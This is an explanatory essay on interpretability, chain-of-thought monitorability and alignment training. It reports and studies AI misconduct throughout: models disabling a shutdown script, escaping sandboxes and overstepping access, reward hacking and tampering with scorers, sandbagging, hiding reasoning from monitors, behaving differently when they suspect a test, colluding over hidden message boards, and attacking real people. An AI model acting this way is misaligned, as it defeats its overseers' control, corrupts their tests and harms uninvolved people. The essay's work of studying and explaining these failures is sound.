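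Extra tests also help less if the model can tell that they are tests. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gathered evidence on this and related problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. During one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The testers could count these cases only because the model wrote the thought in its reasoning.

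Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that testing a model for deception by talking to it is like trying to identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer might be informative, but nobody should rely on it. An engineer can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to an instruction that a programmer wrote, whereas developers of language models only set the conditions of training and then have to investigate what it produced.

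### What each method takes in, gives out and misses

A language model turns each token, which is a word or a piece of one, into a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Each layer changes the list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. No one chose what these numbers mean, so most interpretability methods are attempts to work out what they mean.

Probes are the simplest. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher records the activations, h, for thousands of requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The researcher then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

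probability = σ(w · h + b)

come out near 1 for the harmful requests and near 0 for the others. The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The finished probe costs almost nothing to run. Researchers can also add or subtract a multiple of a direction like w while the model is working, to strengthen or weaken the concept it stands for. They call this steering.

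A probe can detect only what its maker thought to look for, and it may learn to detect the wrong thing. If most of the harmful examples used to train it mention chemicals, it may learn to detect chemistry instead of harm and miss harmful requests about other subjects. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

Sparse dictionaries are meant to find concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Looking at single neurons, the units that produce the activations, doesn't work well because most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated ideas. Amodei explains that this jumble, which researchers call superposition, lets a model store more concepts than it has neurons. The usual tool for untangling it is a sparse autoencoder. It takes in the activations and rewrites them as a sum:

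h ≈ ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is a number, never negative, for how active that feature is at the moment. In its basic form, training looks for the directions and activity levels that make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the original activations. The second penalises activity so that only a few features are active at any time, and the researchers set its weight with λ. People, or more often another AI model, then look at the texts that activate each feature and write a label for it.

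Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. One stood for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. When the company amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. So at least some features influence what the model writes, rather than just correlating with a topic. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. The sum of the features also never reproduces the activations exactly, and it is hard to find out what the remainder was doing.

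Circuit tracing examines how features affect one another. For a single prompt, it produces a diagram of the steps that led to the response. Amodei gives the example of a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the Texas and "capital" features together activate Austin. Researchers have also used circuits to show that a model plans its rhymes ahead when writing poetry.

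Anthropic's version of the method uses features to build a substitute for parts of the model, then calculates how strongly each feature influences later ones. The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so researchers have to check it by changing the same features in the real model. Each diagram also covers only one prompt. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had manually found only a small number of circuits, and he expected there to be millions.

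Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, represent an activation as ordinary text, whereas sparse autoencoders represent it as a list of features. One model takes in an activation and writes a description of it. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained much of the activation's information. Researchers don't have to label millions of features, and anyone can read the output. However, a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. The first model could add plausible details that the second ignores, or the two could come to use phrases in ways that differ from how a human reader would understand them.

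The remaining method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This method needs no access to activations and works on the largest models, but the model's written reasoning can leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

### Understanding models before they become too powerful

Amodei argues that interpretability is urgent because powerful AI may arrive before there is a reliable way to examine it. In 2025 he thought that AI could match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would have bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose even very advanced models, but only within five to ten years. On those estimates, the gap would be at least three years. He calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such systems work, given how much autonomy they will have.

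Amodei hopes for a scan that would find most kinds of problems at once, including lying, power-seeking and weak points that attackers could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct whatever they found and scan it again, much as a doctor orders a second MRI to see whether a drug is working. He argues that this would also help settle the dispute over how dangerous AI is. So far, the case that models might become deceptive has rested mostly on theory, which some people find compelling and others laughable. Evidence from a scan that a model was planning to deceive people would be harder to dismiss.

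To close the gap, he asks more scientists to join the field and other companies to spend more on it. He also wants rules that make developers disclose their safety practices. He supports limits on chip exports to China to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to let interpretability catch up. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nothing published by the end of 2026 suggests the field as a whole is close to that goal. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

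### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress by results on them, and use whichever method worked. Full reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach after years of work, though the team didn't claim that it was impossible or that everyone should abandon it.

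The team's main evidence was its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of its time in 2024. It had mostly tracked how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations for a given number of active features. These scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. The team learned far more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted, for example, that a detector built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget chosen knowledge through its features also went poorly. When Anthropic's researchers steered a model to make it less aware of evaluations during an alignment audit, directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than simpler ones.

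The autoencoders did have successes, mostly where researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. They helped reveal that models internally distinguish people and places they can recall facts about from those they can't, and helped extract a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better by collecting examples of it and training a probe. It moved most of its effort elsewhere because the field was devoting more to the technique than the results justified.

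The team explained another case with a simple method that didn't require examining the model's activations. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looks like an AI system resisting human control. The team read the chain of thought and found that the model was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. The researchers tested this explanation directly by stating that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then complied every time.

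This is good evidence against judging a method by how well it reconstructs activations. It is weaker evidence against ambitious interpretability in general, because sparse autoencoders are only one approach to it, and the DeepMind team had studied them seriously for little more than a year. Amodei and the team also disagree less than their slogans suggest. He supports his case with an experiment in which one group of Anthropic researchers planted a flaw in a model and several other groups had to find it. More than one group succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The DeepMind team recommends this kind of test.

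### Does measuring results drive out understanding?

Critics of the change replied that great discoveries rarely come from people who have to say in advance what a result will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have explained how their theories would change the world before they had them, and they might never have reached them if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. These critics think much of AI safety research now aims at modest reductions in risk that take little effort, and has stopped trying to understand intelligence well enough to solve the problem. A researcher who has to show a better score every few weeks will keep improving the score even after it stops tracking understanding.

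The DeepMind team had anticipated part of this. It gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector would score very well on a badly chosen benchmark but miss any strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how their task could diverge from what they care about. It also accepts tasks that measure understanding itself, such as making a surprising prediction about a model and checking it. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a set period, typically a couple of weeks, but should then show that what they found is useful for something.

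The dispute is partly about how science usually advances. Defenders of the pragmatic approach argue that most progress in any field comes from small steps, and that many small reductions in risk can add up to a large one. Timing also matters, because if very powerful systems are a few years away and resemble today's, methods that work on current models are very valuable even without a theory behind them. If such systems will be very different, those methods may fail on them, and a deeper theory would be more likely to carry over. Some members of the DeepMind team wanted more basic science than others, but they agreed that some researchers should pursue it and that too many already found it more appealing than applied work.

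More radical sceptics doubt that either approach will produce the understanding Amodei wants. They argue that a system with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers may have no explanation that is both short enough for a person to grasp and accurate enough to rely on. Weather is a familiar example, since knowing the physics doesn't provide a brief reason why it will rain on a particular street. These critics add that exciting techniques in the field have often disappointed, and they see the retreat from sparse autoencoders as the latest case.

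Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, is among those who reject this scepticism. He and his colleagues have worked on an approach called causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple explanation exists. One such explanation is that a model answers the Dallas question by first working out the state and then the capital. To test this, a researcher runs the model on a similar question about Oakland and copies the activations that supposedly stand for the state. The researcher then runs the Dallas question again with those activations pasted in. If the explanation is right, the model should now answer Sacramento, the capital of California. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer measures how good the explanation is.

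This shows that a huge network can have a short, partly accurate explanation for a particular ability, but not that there is one for everything a safety team needs to know. An explanation that predicts 95 swaps in 100 would satisfy most scientists. It wouldn't be enough to rule out deception, because a model that rarely deceives people might do so in just the five cases the explanation misses. Researchers can therefore use interpretability to find faults in a model well before they can use it to show that a model has none.

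### Why unsupervised reasoning is informative

Laboratories are already overseeing their models while this debate continues, and they have relied heavily on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written jointly by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations, describes monitoring it as a unique opportunity for safety, though an imperfect one that misses some misbehaviour. The monitor is usually another AI model, because agents produce far more text than people can check. Monitorability is the extent to which such a monitor can catch a system's undesirable behaviour.

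Whether the text stays informative depends on how developers train the model. If they reward the hospital agent for a shorter queue and don't score its reasoning, a chain of thought that includes the words "quick cases first, to shorten the queue" earns the same reward as one that leads to the same ranking without stating that aim. Training then doesn't push the agent to leave those words out, and a monitor can find them.

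Suppose the developers deduct points whenever the monitor spots such an admission. The agent can avoid the penalty by ranking patients properly, but then the queue gets longer and it loses reward. If it keeps the bad ranking and leaves out the admission, it loses no reward, so training will tend to favour the omission. The developers would see fewer admissions and might believe they had fixed the fault.

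Pachocki says that OpenAI has therefore tried to supervise only the outcome of reasoning, not the reasoning itself. When the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up. He acknowledges that this approach has a limit, because a model may have bad tendencies that it can act on without written reasoning, and these may not appear in the text. Developers can monitor only the extra ability that reasoning provides.

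*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them, but the monitor had not been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

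A readable chain of thought can still mislead. In another incident that July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A monitor that trusted the written reasoning would have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

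### Why the chain of thought is getting harder to monitor

Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and he gave three causes.

Earlier models such as o1-preview reasoned privately and then answered, but current models switch constantly between reasoning, using tools and exchanging messages with people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between what they train and what they leave alone. No one has published a good measure of how much damage this does.

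Another cause is that models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Researchers measure this by telling a model to follow a rule in its chain of thought, such as leaving out certain content. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presented models' difficulty in doing this as reassuring. Its newer models struggle much less. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's figures for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out what testers told them to, although they still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

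The third cause is that models can do more without writing anything down. AISI measured this with maths problems that the model had to answer without any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. The jump may be smaller than it looks, since AISI noted when Astra came out that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. Misbehaviour that takes no more thought than such a problem might still leave no trace in the text.

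OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors should have caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that the danger is largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitors, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do.

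OpenAI judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Part of the evidence for better alignment is a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Because Astra is harder to monitor, some of that drop could in principle come from misbehaviour that nobody saw. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that readers should interpret its alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring.

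Monitoring a model's actions alone may not make up for losing the ability to read its reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, not counting the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated series of actions.

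The decline extends beyond one company. Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

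### Whether the decline can be stopped

If monitorability falls simply because models get smarter, it will keep falling as capabilities rise, but if design choices are to blame, developers can make different ones. A press report claimed that OpenAI had used a new technique in Astra that improved performance but may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes this, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintended. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing more about how the model works.

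Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the evidence that would settle it. Monitoring a chain of thought works, they argue, only if five conditions all hold:

1. The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for hard tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model really performed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
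5. Reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions does.

Models that reason better without writing undermine the first condition, and models with more control over the text they write undermine the third. Davies and Bearman proposed one indicator for each condition and checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. None of the three companies reported all five indicators, but each indicator was reported by at least one of them, so full disclosure looks feasible. Much of the published evidence comes from developers' private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without seeing the raw reasoning. Companies have reason to withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it.

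Technical methods might also slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training can make reasoning easier to monitor without using feedback from any particular monitor, so the model doesn't just learn what that monitor misses. The paper warns that a good score on a monitorability benchmark could create false confidence if the reasoning then fails under other monitors. Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors trained directly on activations. That would bring probes and related tools back into everyday oversight, where they would have to work on models whose written reasoning reveals less than it used to.

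For now, a company that preserves monitorability bears most of the burden itself, and a rival that ignores it could gain an advantage. Davies and Bearman note that Astra's results drew considerable criticism and that OpenAI released the model anyway. They take this as a sign that a company's concern for its reputation may not be enough to make it preserve monitorability.

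## Alignment and how it is trained and tested

A monitor can catch misbehaviour only once a model has begun to plan it or carry it out. Alignment training is meant to produce a model that never attempts it. Pachocki distinguishes two things this training might achieve. Goal alignment means that a model tries to accomplish the goal people have set for it. Value alignment means that it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them even when its goals are unclear or in conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile.

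### What the hospital didn't think to forbid

Suppose the hospital tells its referral agent to put the sickest patients first. A goal-aligned agent tries to do that. It works out what the staff mean by "sickest", asks when it can't tell, and gives the hospital's rules more weight than text in a referral letter. The agent that learned to shorten the queue is not goal-aligned, because it pursues what its developers rewarded instead of what the hospital wants.

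Now a manager adds a second order, that by Friday no patient on the list may have waited more than eighteen weeks. There aren't enough appointments to obey both orders honestly. But the agent can change the recorded arrival dates of referrals, and neither order mentions dates. Changing forty of them would meet the manager's target on paper and keep the sickest patients at the front. An agent that cared only about its stated goals would have every reason to do this. A value-aligned agent would leave the dates alone and tell the manager that the orders conflict, because it cares about honesty whether or not a rule requires it.

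Pachocki accepts that the boundary is blurry. One could argue that the manager never wanted false dates, so an agent that properly understood the goal wouldn't have entered them. Pachocki still thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, because smarter systems will encounter situations less and less like anything in their training.

Value alignment is also harder to test. Someone can test goal alignment by giving the agent a goal and watching whether it pursues it. Testing values requires a situation that training didn't cover, and developers can no longer use that situation as a test once they start training on it. Value alignment could also have a drawback, since an agent with principles can apply them against its employer. If the agent thought the hospital's policy on missed appointments was unfair, most people would want it to object but not to quietly reorder the queue.

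### Rewarding what people or principles approve

Pachocki describes two main kinds of alignment training used today. One rewards a model for behaviour that a grader approves. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022).

People first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Call the result the starting model, π₀. It then writes several answers to each of many new prompts, and people choose the ones they prefer. From these choices the developers train a reward model, r, which gives every answer a score. They fit the scores so that, for two answers A and B to a prompt x,

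probability that people prefer A = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the model, now called π, to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the model's answers y. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new model's answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. The developers choose β, which sets the size of the penalty for a given amount of drift. They need the penalty because the reward model only predicts human judgement, and its predictions are least accurate for answers unlike the ones people compared.

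The model that maximises this objective gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the hospital's starting agent guesses at an unreadable letter 90% of the time and hands it to a nurse 10% of the time, and the reward model scores handing it over one point higher than guessing. The trained agent will hand over 23% of such letters if β is 1, 86% if β is 0.25, and nearly all of them if β is 0.1. The same formula would amplify a mistake in the reward model just as strongly. RLHF changes how often a model does things it could already do, because no reward can produce an answer that the starting model had no chance of giving.

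This works well on ordinary requests, because most of them resemble something the graders have seen. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

People are slow and expensive graders, so AI systems now do most of the grading. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of principles for a model to follow. The model answered harmful requests, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite its answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. An AI grader then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices instead of human ones to train the reward model on questions of harm. A written principle can cover more cases than a set of human judgements, since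 a grader can apply "be honest" to an answer that no person has looked at.

But a grader can reward only what happens in training. The hospital's developers might penalise the agent whenever it cancels an appointment without permission, but never create a case in which changing a date would help. Whether the agent leaves dates alone then depends on how broadly it generalises from the penalty for cancelling. Pachocki gives a real example from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They kept to a limit against manipulating people to gain access, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

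### Building on characters the model already knows

The other kind of training is meant to avoid such gaps by using what a model learned in pretraining. To predict text well, a model has to learn how different sorts of people write and behave, including careful doctors and con artists. Developers can add training text that shows AI systems behaving well. They can also train the model to stay close to one good character, or persona, that it can already portray. If this works, nobody has to write a rule about arrival dates, because the model has already learned from its training text that a conscientious doctor doesn't falsify records.

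Some of the best evidence that models generalise in this way comes from an experiment that made a model's behaviour worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant gave the user insecure code without saying it was insecure. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both versions, so the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write it.

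The effects of good examples can also generalize. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding more documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining data cut the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

Pachocki says the weakness of this approach is that heavy training on very hard goals can distort an agent's character. For example, an agent that thinks like a conscientious doctor might be rewarded over millions of attempts for meeting a waiting-time target that it can rarely meet honestly. Any reasoning that leads to meeting the target earns a reward, including bad arguments that sound like a doctor's. The agent may come to reason that the recorded dates were probably wrong anyway, or that patients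 worry less when the figures look good. It would still sound caring, but its caring thoughts would no longer keep it from cheating.

Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, which he doesn't name. His description fits Claude Mythos 5, which often justified attacks on real people with invalid arguments that they were part of a simulation.

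### When cheating pays

Both approaches are open to reward hacking, the same fault the hospital agent showed when it shortened its queue. In an early example from 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched its attempts on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

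A model can start cheating without planning to. Suppose a coding task is so hard that the model never solves it honestly, but one attempt in a thousand happens to pass the tests by a trick. Only the trick earns a reward, so training makes it more common until the model uses it nearly every time. This is more likely with harder tasks, and if a task is impossible, cheating is the only way to score.

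Reward hacking would be mostly a nuisance if it stayed within the task. In late 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it spreads, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a test program stop early and report success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's training that they had picked because the tricks worked on them.

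The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests for quite different kinds of misbehaviour, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers asked simple questions such as what its goals were, half of its responses contained private reasoning about hiding hostile aims behind a friendly answer. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people with malicious purposes.

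The researchers then tried to repair the model with RLHF, using ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. This is another example of the coverage problem, and it could easily mislead a developer who tested the model mainly by chatting with it.

A one-line change to the instructions during training, which presented the cheating as acceptable, worked better. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is the same as for the class on computer security. A model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the kind of assistant that defies people. Permission prevents this because the model learns only that cheating is allowed in that setting. Closing the loopholes so that the model never learned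 to cheat also worked, as did including more varied situations in its safety training.

The rates don't predict how ordinary models will behave, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks that rewarded their use. The experiment does show that misalignment can spread from realistic training tasks without anyone rewarding it directly. Inoculation limits the spread, but the resulting model has still practiced cheating a lot.

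### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents cheated together on a much larger scale. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. To pass a task, an agent had to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

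The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many of those with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. But METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to examine how they got their answers and fail them for cheating. They spent the following days trying to fool or tamper with that scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how it worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had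 never switched on this check.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. Others risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs early, to gather information for the rest. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

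These agents pursued a passing score very persistently, and many of them knew they were breaking the limits of their assignment, so more knowledge of the rules wouldn't have helped much. Their behavior looks like reward hacking by agents that could plan and cooperate, which is a failure of goal alignment because OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking skill, not to see them get a high score by any means. It is also a failure of value alignment, since decent principles would have stopped them from attacking an uninvolved company even if the score had been a legitimate goal.

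The evidence on how representative they were is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

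The investigators couldn't establish how training had produced these motives. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope covered a single week in July, and they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had closed off after the incident. METR had already called for inquiries into how motives like these arise. Until someone carries out such an inquiry on this model, the resemblance to Anthropic's 2025 experiment suggests but doesn't show that the same process produced its motives.

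### Fewer escapes from a weak sandbox

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts, which didn't include those from one of the four cases. It later scanned 481 million and found no other cases as severe.

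Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) separately assessed Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders during AISI testing. It reported that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

Simulated attacks on software encourage a model to break into things, so its behaviour in them may not show what it would do in ordinary work. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) of Anthropic describe a more relevant test, which gives a model a routine task and an opportunity to overstep. They put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leave something outside it that would help the model finish its task. The hospital agent would be in a similar position if it were stuck on a question and discovered that its login also opened the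 staff's private files, one of which contained the answer.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, probably the same ones. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. These figures measure how often a model does this without being told to, whereas AISI's higher figures for Mythos 5.2 come from tests in which it was told to escape.

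O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent models still reach out of the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. So most of the improvement seems to be in what models do after they find a gap in the sandbox. That improvement is worth having, but an agent that opens private files has still seen what is in them, even if it then closes them.

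Simple measures at deployment made models reach outside their sandbox up to 96% less often. One measure O'Rahilly and Kaviani discuss is describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. To the extent that this works, a model that oversteps may have misjudged what its users allow rather than decided to ignore them. Clear rules can correct that misjudgement, but they cannot replace value alignment, which is supposed to work where nobody thought to write a rule.

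### Better values or better recognition of tests

The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Anthropic has trained better behaviour into its models, or that newer models are better at recognising tests. Suspicion of being tested appears more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Pogorelec reports Anthropic's view that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their comparison, but disagreed over whether later models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the evaluation.

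One way to check whether a model behaves differently under test is to tell it that it is being tested. The blogger peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.1 took the forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs, and in 53% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, the added line cut the rate from 34% to 7%.

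The most worrying reading is that Fable 5.2 behaves well when it thinks someone is checking. Another possibility is that it stops cheating in order to do what the testers asked, since the line also tells it that they care about how it behaves. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor. Better training could explain part of that drop, or Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of those runs without being told. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

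Better values are a less convincing explanation given other observations in the same post. On a set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But some of its apparently honest solutions came with false descriptions of what the code did. The model also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary coding task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice estimates that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A model that had become generally more honest should have improved in these areas too.

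The sandbox results give some evidence the other way. Opus 5.5 crossed the boundary at almost the same low rate as Mythos 5.2, although it shows less awareness of being tested. If recognising tests fully explained the low rates, one would expect a clearer difference between the models. This evidence is weak because the measures of awareness come from other tests, and both models might easily recognise this one. Anthropic may also have trained its newer models on similar situations after the summer's incidents, which would lower the rate without changing the models' general values or their ability to spot tests.

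Developers want a model to behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, a property that cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. Test results for such a model would be informative even if it recognised every test. Anthropic asks for this property in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. But cheema argues that the system card for Mythos 5.2 does not make clear how often the model suspects a test, and gives little or no estimate of how much this suspicion changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

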